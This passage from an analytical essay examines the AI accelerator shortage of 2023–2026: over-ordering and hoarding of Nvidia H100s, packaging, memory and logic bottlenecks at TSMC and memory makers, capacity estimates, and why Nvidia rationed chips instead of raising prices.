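Orders can also grow as they pass up a supply chain. If wholesalers inflate their orders to a manufacturer, retailers may expect the wholesalers to run short and inflate theirs too. A start-up's request for H100s might pass through a cloud company and a server builder before it reached Nvidia, and each could add a safety margin. Buyers can also place the same order several times. During perceived shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, according to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, customers ordered from several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. All H100s came from Nvidia, but a start-up could ask several clouds for the same thousand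 chips, and Pascal describes founders going from one cloud to the next. Nvidia asked clouds who the end customer was, which would have exposed some of these duplicates.

Long waits make orders more erratic even if nobody is gaming the system. In another of Lee and colleagues' models, a shop that has a good month expects the next few months to be good too, and orders enough to cover all the time until delivery. Their result implies that

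variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*^(L+1))(1 − *ρ*^(L+2)) ÷ (1 − *ρ*),

where *L* is the lead time in months and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly one month's demand carries over into the next. If *ρ* is 0.8, the variance of orders is about 4 times that of sales with a three-month lead time and about 8 times with a twelve-month one. AI companies were building up capacity rather than restocking shelves, so the exact ratios do not carry over, but the direction probably does. A long queue in 2023 gave buyers a reason to place larger orders, and these would have made the queue longer still.

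### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, went through the best-known bust of this kind. In one quarter of its 2001 financial year, it took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. Cisco (2001) said it had stocked up on components with long lead times, and committed to buying more, because they had been scarce. Demand for its products then dropped suddenly. By the end of July, it had sold or used stock that accounted for only $138 million of the charge. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Cisco's sales had fallen 30% and that it was laying off 8,500 workers.

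Some of the demand had never been real. According to a teaching case from ICMR, many of Cisco's customers had ordered similar equipment from its competitors and planned to buy from whichever company delivered first. The business magazine CFO found that component buyers also overstated their demand. An analyst told it that an equipment maker might claim to need 200% more than it did to move up a supplier's priority list. When the boom ended, American orders for communications equipment fell 60.8% in a year, and capacity use among makers of semiconductors and related components fell from 97% to 66% within three quarters.

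It is hard to say how much of this was due to over-ordering, because the end of the dot-com boom also reduced real demand. MHL News describes a later model in which a manufacturer mistakes duplicate orders for separate customers. In one example the manufacturer builds 20% too much capacity, but under other assumptions it builds too little, and one of the researchers cautioned that the model was "not very realistic". Cisco's case is more useful as an example of what to look for, namely orders that fall by more than half within a year and stock that the seller cannot sell.

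### Hoarding and reselling

There were signs of over-ordering in the accelerator market too. A cloud executive suggested to Pascal that companies were hoarding GPUs because they saw them as protection against competitors, and that this made GPUs scarcer and more attractive to hoard.

A company that exaggerates its needs asks for two chips in the hope of getting one, while a company that hoards wants both but does not need the second yet. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* found hoarding even where exaggeration could not help. The grocery chain in that study filled orders first come, first served, so a store that asked for too much would have received too much. Stores were still about a third more likely to order a product when the warehouse was running low. When a shortage ends, exaggeration should show up as cancelled orders, and hoarding as idle or resold goods.

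In early 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that some companies were reselling H100s and others were cutting their orders, because chips had become easier to get and unused ones were expensive to keep. Amazon had also begun to let customers book GPUs for short periods, which gave them less reason to own chips. The report does not include the number of chips resold or orders cut, so the changes could have involved only a few start-ups or a substantial part of the market.

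The surplus does not seem to have extended to the largest buyers. Companies training their own large language models needed tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and some were still waiting several months for them. Nvidia had not had to lower its prices. A company's 500 spare H100s were of little use to a laboratory that needed 50,000 in one place on a fast network.

### Did orders collapse when deliveries rose?

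Nvidia's sales rose once buyers could get what they needed, when they should have fallen if the queue of 2023 had been mostly over-ordering. Its total revenue for the three months to 28 January 2024 was $22.1 billion, according to CIO Dive, up 22% from the previous quarter and 265% from a year earlier. Its data-centre revenue kept rising through 2024 and 2025, and by October 2024 buyers had booked the next year's supply of Blackwell chips. Orders did not collapse as they did for communications equipment in 2001, and somebody was willing to pay for the chips when they arrived, whatever buyers' motives for ordering them.

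Rising deliveries alone don't explain how quickly the wait fell. If the backlog had stayed the same, a 22% rise in deliveries would have cut a nine-month wait to a little over seven months, but the reported wait fell to three or four. The simple queue formula, with revenue as a rough stand-in for deliveries, implies that the backlog shrank by 40% to 70% in a few months. Part of that drop may not be real, if the longest waits applied only to server builders at the back of the queue. Some buyers may also have been holding out for a newer chip, since Huang told investors in February 2024 that demand for the H200, the H100's successor within the same generation, would exceed supply. Even so, cancellations of padded orders very likely played some part.

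High sales also can't show whether anyone was using the chips. Motorola could not make enough mobile phones for the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, so its distributors drastically over-ordered in late 1994. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* recounts that Motorola then reported record quarterly earnings, and its shares fell almost 10% once investors realised that phones were piling up at dealers. Nvidia's revenue likewise includes every chip it sells, whether or not the buyer uses it. Some cloud providers may have bought H100s for customers who never came, which would fit with the fall in rental prices during 2024.

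Idle chips are less likely to explain the growth as a whole. Motorola's surplus came to light within months, whereas Nvidia's customers would have had to keep adding to a surplus for two years, at a rising rate, while the chips lost value. A smaller stockpile is quite possible, and so is a new round of over-ordering. Buyers who had waited most of a year for H100s had good reason to order Blackwell chips early and in large quantities, so the year of bookings that Morgan Stanley reported may have included some excess orders.

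## Which manufacturing steps held back output?

Manufacturers need a logic die, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity to finish an accelerator, and running out of any one of them stops production. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in 2023. Memory became scarcer than packaging during 2025, and by late 2026 TSMC was also short of its most advanced logic wafers.

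### From wafer to finished accelerator

Chipmakers build the dies for advanced chips on silicon discs 300 mm across, called wafers, and then cut the wafers up. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the designer ships the finished accelerator, and that CoWoS packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment. The HBM has to be available when packaging starts.

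| Weeks before shipment | Step |
| --- | --- |
| About 16 | TSMC is making the logic wafer |
| About 10 | TSMC completes the wafer, then tests it and cuts it up |
| About 8 | The logic die and HBM enter CoWoS packaging |
| Last few weeks | Final assembly and testing |

In its full methodology, Epoch AI estimates ten weeks from the completion of the wafer, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. If TSMC takes about 16 weeks to make the wafer, the total is about 26 weeks, which matches the six months that one of Pascal's contacts estimated for an H100.

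These lags set a minimum delay even when every factory has spare capacity. Nvidia announced its surge in demand in May 2023. Extra logic wafers ordered that month would have become H100s in about November, though any spare dies already in stock could have become H100s sooner.

### What CoWoS does

An accelerator has to read a language model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the parameters arrive too slowly. HBM is fast mainly because its connection to the logic die is wide. Each stack has 1,024 data lines in the generations that the H100 and Blackwell use, so an H100 with five working stacks needs more than 5,000 lines, all within a few millimetres.

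Ordinary packaging mounts a chip on an organic substrate, essentially a small circuit board, whose wires are too coarse for the dense connections between a logic die and its memory. CoWoS adds an interposer, a thin layer of silicon between the chips and the substrate. TSMC makes the interposer much as it makes chips, so the wires can be very fine and the logic die can sit right beside the memory. Epoch AI calls CoWoS a chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections.

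CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is named for the order of its steps. TSMC attaches the dies and memory to a wafer of interposers ("chip on wafer"), cuts that wafer into separate packages, and mounts each package on a substrate.

A chip designer can avoid CoWoS by giving up HBM, as Nvidia did with its cheaper A10G, which has ordinary graphics memory on its circuit board. But that memory is several times slower than the H100's, which makes the A10G a poor choice for training large models. Only TSMC could package H100s in quantity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current accelerators need.

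### The packaging shortage of 2023

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Nikkei that the problem was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", not a shortage of AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*, he said that demand for CoWoS had unexpectedly tripled in a year and that TSMC was meeting about 80% of it. He expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months, once TSMC had expanded.

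Nvidia gave much the same explanation. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA* reports that Charlie Boyle, who ran the company's DGX server business, said people who spoke of a GPU shortage really meant a shortage of some component on the board. He also denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand, but his denial is harder to believe if packaging orders had tripled without warning.

Liu is fairly credible because he was blaming his own company's factories, but his figures are rougher. If TSMC had met all of the previous year's demand, meeting 80% of tripled demand would mean it was already packaging 2.4 times as many wafers as a year earlier. That is possible if it had a lot of spare capacity in 2022. Otherwise, some of the additional orders were probably for later delivery, and the immediate shortfall was smaller than his figures suggest.

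### How many H100s come from a CoWoS wafer?

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry analysts' year-end estimates of it in wafers per month. To convert wafers into accelerators, it works out the size of the interposer each product needs and how many fit on a wafer.

The H100's logic die, for example, covers 814 square millimetres and has six positions for memory stacks around it, one of which holds a dummy. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 mm for each stack. With three stacks on either side of the die, the interposer measures about 48 by 33 mm, and about 30 fit on a wafer, excluding the unusable edge. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 95% to 99%, which gives about 29 working H100s per wafer.

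| End of | CoWoS wafers a month | Equivalent in H100s a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 380,000–460,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 1.0–1.2 million |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9–2.2 million |

Some press reports instead used the number of logic dies that fit on a wafer, about 60 for the H100. This doubles the estimate because it ignores the space memory takes up on the interposer.

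The last column measures total CoWoS capacity, not Nvidia's output. Other chip designers also use CoWoS, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia took 53% of the capacity in 2024. If its share was the same at the end of 2023, Nvidia could have packaged roughly 600,000 to 740,000 H100s a quarter. Omdia's estimate of nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s for August to October 2023 looks high next to Nvidia's revenue, but it is physically possible.

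If Liu's 80% applied to capacity at the end of 2023, customers wanted about 3,600 more wafers a month than TSMC could process. By the same conversion, that is enough for roughly 300,000 H100s a quarter, close to Pascal's figure of a few hundred thousand for excess demand, although Liu was speaking of all CoWoS customers, not only Nvidia.

Later accelerators take up more of each wafer. A Blackwell package has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and only about 16 packages would fit on a wafer if each die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but a line that switched from H100s to Blackwell produced only about half as many accelerators per wafer. Each Blackwell accelerator was much more powerful than an H100, so chip counts understate progress.

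### Why packaging took time to expand

The quickest way to add capacity was to put more tools into existing packaging plants. TSMC was doing this by the autumn of 2023, but did not expect to double capacity until the end of 2024. New plants took longer. TSMC had announced one near Miaoli, in Taiwan, costing about $2.9 billion, but Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, mentions a rumour that it would open in 2027, too late to help buyers who were waiting for an H100.

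Packaging specialists such as ASE and Amkor had similar technology but were slow to invest in it. Analysts cited by Shilov say this is because the work is risky for the margin it earns. A firm that spoils a package with four logic dies and eight stacks of memory loses hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of parts, rather than the one chip in an ordinary package.

Yield, the share of packages that work, became a problem with Blackwell. The H100 used a mature version of CoWoS with one large silicon interposer, while Blackwell needed a newer version, CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges. According to Epoch AI, yields were lower at first, but a change to the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) solved the problem by late 2024. Low yields are especially harmful in a shortage because each failed package also wastes its logic die and memory. If yield falls from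 97% to 80%, the same wafers and memory produce about 18% fewer accelerators.

Even so, packaging was one of the easier parts of the supply chain to expand. Going by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024, when TSMC had promised only to double it, and nearly doubled again in 2025. The two increases together took less time than TSMC needs to bring one new logic factory to full output. Packaging therefore limited supply for about 18 months, but would not have limited it over three years.

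The cost of packaging did very little to hold back output. Epoch AI prices the type of CoWoS wafer used for the H100 at $12,000, or about $400 per H100, while Nvidia's customers were paying around $30,000 per chip. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for an input like this generally barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the real danger to a buyer is losing the input. Nvidia could easily have afforded to pay double for packaging in 2023, but for several quarters TSMC had almost none left to sell.

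### Measuring all three components

Logic dies and HBM might have been as scarce as packaging. Epoch AI's component study is the most systematic attempt to find out, and it covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

1. Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators of each type the four sold in each quarter, mostly from company revenue.
2. It moves those chips back in time by the production lags, and adds chips that the companies made but had not sold.
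3. It multiplies the number of chips by the logic, packaging and memory in each, with an allowance for failures.
4. It divides the result by an estimate of world supply.

For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer, such as $17,500 for the 5-nanometre process, and adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. For packaging, it assumes capacity changed at a constant rate between year-end figures. For HBM, it works from suppliers' revenue and market shares, and checks the totals against Micron's estimates of an $18 billion market in 2024 and a $35 billion market in 2025.

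The most accelerators that manufacturers can finish is the smallest of three quantities:

- logic wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that survive;
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that survive;
- gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × share of packages that survive.

(An accelerator with two logic dies needs half the dies per wafer in the first line.)

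At the height of the shortage, TSMC could make far more dies than it could package. In early 2024 it was making about 116,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometre family of processes, which includes the one used for the H100. If 70% of dies worked, each wafer could supply about 41 H100s. If TSMC had made only H100 dies on those lines, it would have had enough for about 4.7 million H100s a month, but packaging for less than a tenth of them.

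This study is the source of Epoch AI's estimate that the four used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. For CoWoS packaging, it also gives 87% over the whole year and 80% to 85% late in the year. Most of the difference comes from the periods these figures cover. The four took 99% of packaging in the first quarter of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three, which averages to about 87% after accounting for growth in capacity. The figure of over 90% divides the same consumption, roughly 560,000 wafers, by the smaller supply from about November 2024 to November 2025, which gives about 93%.

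Liu's forecast fits these numbers well. It pointed to March 2025, eighteen months after September 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that packaging was tightest in the two quarters up to then and eased in the next one. TSMC's C.C. Wei had been more optimistic. Shilov quotes him as expecting some relief towards the end of 2024, but the four designers were using 98% of capacity at that point.

The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI warns against reading too much into single quarters. In many runs of its model, the four designers use more packaging in the first quarter of 2025 than existed. The annual totals are probably more reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to the bank JP Morgan's figure of 192,000. Their 2025 figures for Google differ more, with 81,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JP Morgan, though the bank may have included chips for other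 companies.

A share below 100% does not show that a factory had room to spare, either. Some of the remainder belonged to smaller designers, and some was the wrong kind of capacity. In mid-2025, stocks built up for the older version of CoWoS while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needed, stayed tight. The packaging shortage had eased since the previous winter, but VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* reports that in October TSMC still described its capacity for AI chips as very tight in both logic and packaging.

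Some of that winter's packaging capacity was also wasted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips when the US government restricted them in April 2025. Most had been packaged between December and February, when capacity was scarcest. If an H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H100, these chips used 21,000 to 24,000 CoWoS wafers, more than half a month of TSMC's CoWoS output at the time. Nvidia might otherwise have used that capacity for chips that customers were waiting for.

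### Why logic was the softer limit

TSMC's advanced logic lines were busy in 2024 and 2025 too, but AI chips took only a small share of their output. The rest went into products such as phones, personal computers and networking equipment, so AI companies had plenty of other buyers to outbid. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

| Component | Four designers' share in 2025 | Most they could have gained by taking all the rest |
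| --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 15% more |
| HBM | 90% | 11% more |
| Advanced logic | 10% | Ten times as much |

(The 10% for logic is from Epoch AI's full methodology. Its other pages give 11% and 12%.)

To double their use of logic, the four would have needed about a ninth of the wafers that went to everyone else. Doubling their use of HBM would have required more than the world's entire supply.

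They could also have afforded to bid more for wafers. At $17,500 a wafer, an H100's logic die costs around $430. Nvidia could have paid several times that and still made a large profit on each chip. A phone maker, whose product sells for a thousand dollars or less, could not have matched such prices for long.

TSMC does not auction its wafers. In July 2026 Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC also plans capacity with its customers years ahead. The limit on logic can fairly be called softer, but an AI designer would still have had to negotiate for a phone maker's wafers and wait for them.

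### Why memory tightened in 2025

In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers took about 64% of the world's HBM. Their share reached 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole output for the year.

Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose mainly because each new accelerator needed more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, an H200 has 141, and the two main Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, have 192 and 288. A million B300s therefore need 3.6 times as much HBM as a million H100s. TSMC's new packaging lines also allowed designers to produce more accelerators. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world HBM market roughly doubled.

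Export controls contributed to the rise in the four designers' share. In December 2024 Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM before new US restrictions took effect. Samsung alone may have sent them 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. The restrictions then removed most of these buyers, which raised the American designers' share and, if anything, left more memory for them. The jump between those two quarters therefore overstates how much scarcer memory became. The later rise to 97% is better evidence of scarcity, because the designers took almost all of a growing supply.

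The 97% figure includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into accelerators, and Epoch AI assigns 70% of that stockpile to the final quarter. If Nvidia was buying ahead because it expected a shortage, some of the purchases in the 97% were precautionary. Epoch AI also measures HBM in dollars, so a gigabyte of newer, more expensive memory counts for more than a gigabyte of an older type.

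Spending on components also shifted toward memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Their total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up roughly $20 billion of the increase.

When memory makers switch existing factories to HBM, they produce less memory for phones and computers. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the next generation, HBM4, may take nearly four times as much. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027, although large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

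### Logic becomes a hard limit in 2026

Most accelerators of 2025 used processes from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. (The numbers label generations of technology, and a smaller number means a newer one.) In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin (the generation after Blackwell), Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all moved to 3 nanometres at about the same time. They were made on production lines where Apple and other phone-chip designers were already the main customers.

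The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This is a narrower pool than the one in Epoch AI's study, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. Outbidding other buyers becomes less useful as AI's share grows. If all other buyers gave up their wafers, AI designers could gain two-thirds more at a 60% share, but only 16% more at 86%.

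SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to run these lines at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC was doing some of the processing steps in other factories. It thought smartphones could free up more capacity, because expensive memory was weakening demand for phones and TSMC could redirect the wafers that phone makers no longer wanted. It calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers for smartphones would supply about 700,000 Rubin chips. HBM uses so many wafers that it has probably helped to make phone memory expensive, so the memory shortage may be easing the logic shortage a little.

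Wei told analysts in July 2026 that the gap between demand and supply was "very big", without giving a number. He was well placed to judge it, but he said that although he believed what each customer told him about its needs, the total could not be true. TSMC marks the total down and checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure that its chips don't end up in storage. That should remove some over-ordering from its plans, though probably not all of it.

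TSMC can add some capacity quickly by getting more out of existing factories and converted 5-nanometre tools, but new factories take longer. It is building three new 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it added another in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. udn's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) says TSMC's second Arizona factory will start production in the third quarter of 2027 and the Japanese factory in 2028, while the new Tainan factory will begin mass production in the first half of 2028.

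In July TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 by $8 billion, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei attributed this mainly to higher demand but also to rising tool prices, so not all of the increase buys extra capacity. TSMC kept the new budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July 2026 the company needed 1.9 times as many tools for the year as it had expected at the end of 2025. udn's *台積電：AI產能追不上需求 20座晶圓廠同時蓋廠也不夠應付* (2026) also reports him saying that building nearly 20 factories at once was still not enough to catch up with demand. TSMC's finance chief had told investors in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. Both statements can be true if the plans are on schedule but too small for the demand that has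 appeared since.

### Packaging is still tight

Logic became a bottleneck while packaging remained one. In the July call, Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed competition from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. His account is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's view of packaging as a constraint of earlier years. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) likewise found that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply in the third quarter.

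Several steps can limit output at once because designers and suppliers plan together. Without that planning, the scarcest component would leave some of the others unused. Nvidia has little reason to buy logic dies that nobody can package, and TSMC has little reason to build more packaging lines than the supply of dies can fill. When all the components are scarce, making more of one raises output only until another runs short.

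Estimates of CoWoS capacity in wafers a month differ quite widely.

| Origin | 2026 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemiWiki and DigiTimes, in Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 at year-end | |
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 |
| DigiTimes, by Chen | | At least 200,000 in 2027 |
| TechNews, in AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 at year-end | 260,000 by 2028 |

The TrendForce figures are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and the highest figure for 2026 is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The estimates for 2026 imply growth of 30% to 85% from about 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025. The estimates are also inconsistent about 2027. Doubling at a steady rate from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers over two years would give about 184,000 at the end of 2027, below both estimates for that year. Some figures may be averages and others year-end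 targets, and analysts may disagree about whether to count work that TSMC sends to other firms.

Tool deliveries are a reason to doubt that the higher figures for 2027 can apply to the whole year. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported that lead times for packaging equipment were at least seven to nine months and that TSMC had still not decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. Tools ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027, and TSMC would then have to install them. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has stopped haggling over prices and features to get its tools on time.

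Testing has also become slower. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a chip from the H100's generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Blackwell has two large dies, so the increase per die is smaller, but each machine still tests far fewer accelerators. Wei confirmed in July that testers were in short supply and that TSMC was spending more on them.

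The rumoured price rise is small compared with these delays. TrendForce's sources say TSMC may charge up to 20% more for CoWoS, but TSMC has not confirmed this. Epoch AI prices the type of wafer Blackwell uses at $17,000. At 16 packages per wafer, a 20% increase would add a little over $200 to each accelerator. Designers who want more 2- or 3-nanometre wafers than TSMC has allotted them might pay up to 25% extra, which is also modest for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

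Other companies will take on some of the packaging, mostly from 2028. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC, with output rising from the first half of 2028. Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, places small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of an interposer. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese analysts who expect EMIB-T capacity to equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

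Larger packages will use up part of this new capacity. Package size is usually measured in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. According to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages with a yield of at least 98% and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 with room for up to 20 stacks of HBM. No more than five 14-reticle packages could fit on a wafer that once held 30 H100s.

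## Why did Nvidia ration chips instead of charging more?

TSMC could package only a limited number of H100s in 2023, so Nvidia couldn't supply every buyer. It could have raised the price until demand fell to match supply. Instead it raised the price by less than that and chose which buyers got chips.

In the invented market, where the posted price is $30,000 and the clearing price is $48,000, that choice costs the seller $9 billion a year. The real sum is unknown but was probably large. AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia expected to ship 550,000 H100s that year, fewer than Omdia's estimates imply. Charging $10,000 more for each would have brought in another $5.5 billion, nearly all of it profit.

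### How Nvidia shared out the chips

Much of the detail about 2023 comes from the anonymous executives in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*. They said each customer had a quota, but a cloud company could get more chips by naming the end user. For example, if Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for the start-up Inflection, and Nvidia liked the idea, those chips would not count against Microsoft's quota. Nvidia reportedly preferred famous companies and start-ups with strong pedigrees. One executive pointed out that Nvidia had invested in both Inflection and CoreWeave, where Inflection was testing a large H100 cluster.

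Huang, then chief executive, described something similar in public. In February 2024, an analyst asked him how Nvidia divided its chips among customers who compete with each other. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* records him saying that Nvidia could get a "twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud company and bringing it a customer at the same time. He also said that "we allocate fairly" and that Nvidia tried not to allocate chips unnecessarily, for example to a data centre that wasn't ready for them.

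He did not explain what "fairly" meant. It could have meant filling the same fraction of every order, or serving whoever asked first, but neither fits with giving extra chips to favoured end users. The rule about unready data centres would have kept some chips from sitting idle. It would also have made orders harder to inflate, since a buyer needed a building to put the chips in.

| Practice | Evidence |
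| --- | --- |
| A quota for each customer | Pascal's sources; Huang said that cloud companies knew their allocations |
| Extra chips for a named end user | Pascal's sources; partly supported by Huang's "twofer" remark |
| No chips for unready data centres | Huang, on the record |
| Early H100s for CoreWeave | CoreWeave was first to offer them; Nvidia's motive is Pascal's guess |
| Fewer chips for clouds with rival designs | Speculation, by Pascal's own account |

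Pascal estimated that by August 2023 CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google's cloud had about 25,000. He presumed that Nvidia wanted more competition among the large clouds, and noted that Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave.

Nvidia's alleged preference for clouds without rival chips is harder to assess. Google and Amazon already offered their own accelerators and seemed to have a worse relationship with Nvidia than Oracle did. But Google may have wanted fewer H100s because it had TPUs, and both companies had been slow to adopt the InfiniBand networking that start-ups asked for. Microsoft was also designing a rival chip, yet Omdia later estimated that Microsoft was one of Nvidia's two largest H100 customers.

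By September 2024 the rationing was straining relations with customers. According to Fortune (2024), Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that deliveries had become "really emotional" because they affected customers' revenue and competitiveness, and called the situation "really tense". Four customers had provided nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in the previous quarter, so upsetting even one would have been a serious problem.

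Sales have stayed concentrated since. In the year to January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). For the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported three direct customers at 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue, or 54% in total. A direct customer can be a server builder rather than the company that uses the chips. But none of these three can have been a Taiwanese builder such as Quanta, because Nvidia attributed only about 15% of that quarter's revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan.

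Buyers sometimes redirected chips themselves. Elon Musk, who runs both the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, gave xAI some Nvidia chips meant for training Tesla's self-driving software, Fortune reports. This was Musk's decision, so it is little evidence of Nvidia's preferences. But he was evidently willing to risk angering Tesla's shareholders to get chips to xAI sooner.

### What a seller can gain from a low price

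The closest economic account of this behaviour is Haddock and McChesney's *Why Do Firms Contrive Shortages?* (1994), which argues that when demand rises temporarily, a firm may earn more in the long run by rationing than by charging the clearing price. The argument depends on buyers having knowledge specific to the product, which for Nvidia's customers means the programs and skills they have built up around CUDA. A developer who switches to AMD because of high prices has to learn AMD's tools, and then has less reason to come back.

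Losing customers can easily cost a seller more than charging a low price. At $30,000 a chip and a 75% gross margin, the seller in the invented market makes $22,500 on each chip, so the $9 billion it gives up by charging less than the clearing price equals the profit on 400,000 later sales. If it would otherwise keep selling 500,000 chips a year, losing a fifth of those sales over the next four years would wipe out the gain from charging the clearing price. If sales would otherwise double every year, losing about 6% of them over three years would do the same. Nvidia's sales grew faster than that at first.

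Haddock and McChesney also predict that such a seller will look after loyal buyers who have to wait, largely ignore occasional ones, and discourage resale. Some of this fits Nvidia. Kress, its finance chief, said in February 2024 that the customers it worked with on allocation had been partners for many years and shared their plans for new clusters in advance. Asking cloud companies to name the end user would also have made resale harder, whether or not Nvidia intended that. Large allocations to newcomers such as CoreWeave and Inflection fit less well, unless Nvidia was choosing its future loyal customers. The theory is also about temporary surges, so it suits 2023 better than 2026, when Nvidia had little reason to expect demand to fall back soon.

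Another possible reason is that buyers resent a seller who profits from a shortage. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Some 82% called it unfair. People were much more willing to accept a price rise that passed on higher costs.

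A cloud company negotiating for 50,000 accelerators is in a different position from a householder with a snowed-in drive, and it probably cares less about fairness than about its own costs. Nvidia also told investors that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, although the survey's respondents would have accepted price increases that passed on higher costs. Its prices seem slow to change for any reason, which Carlton found is common among manufacturers.

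Rationing can seem unfair too. Bet On It's *Unfair Shortages* asks why goods should go to "the lucky and well-connected", which is roughly how the H100 market looked to a start-up without famous founders. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, suggests that Huang had to reassure such buyers because they might over-order or turn to AMD if they suspected favouritism.

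A low price also gives customers less reason to design their own chips. Suppose a hyperscaler needs 100,000 accelerators and could develop an equivalent one for $2 billion, plus $20,000 for each chip it makes (these numbers are invented). Its own chips would cost $4 billion in total. Nvidia's would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, so the hyperscaler would buy them. At $48,000 each, they would cost $4.8 billion, so it would design its own.

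The effect was limited, because Google and Amazon were developing accelerators anyway. A rival also couldn't have taken many of Nvidia's sales in 2023, since it would have needed the same scarce packaging from TSMC. But a chip takes years to develop, so Nvidia had to consider what its 2023 prices would lead customers to build by 2026.

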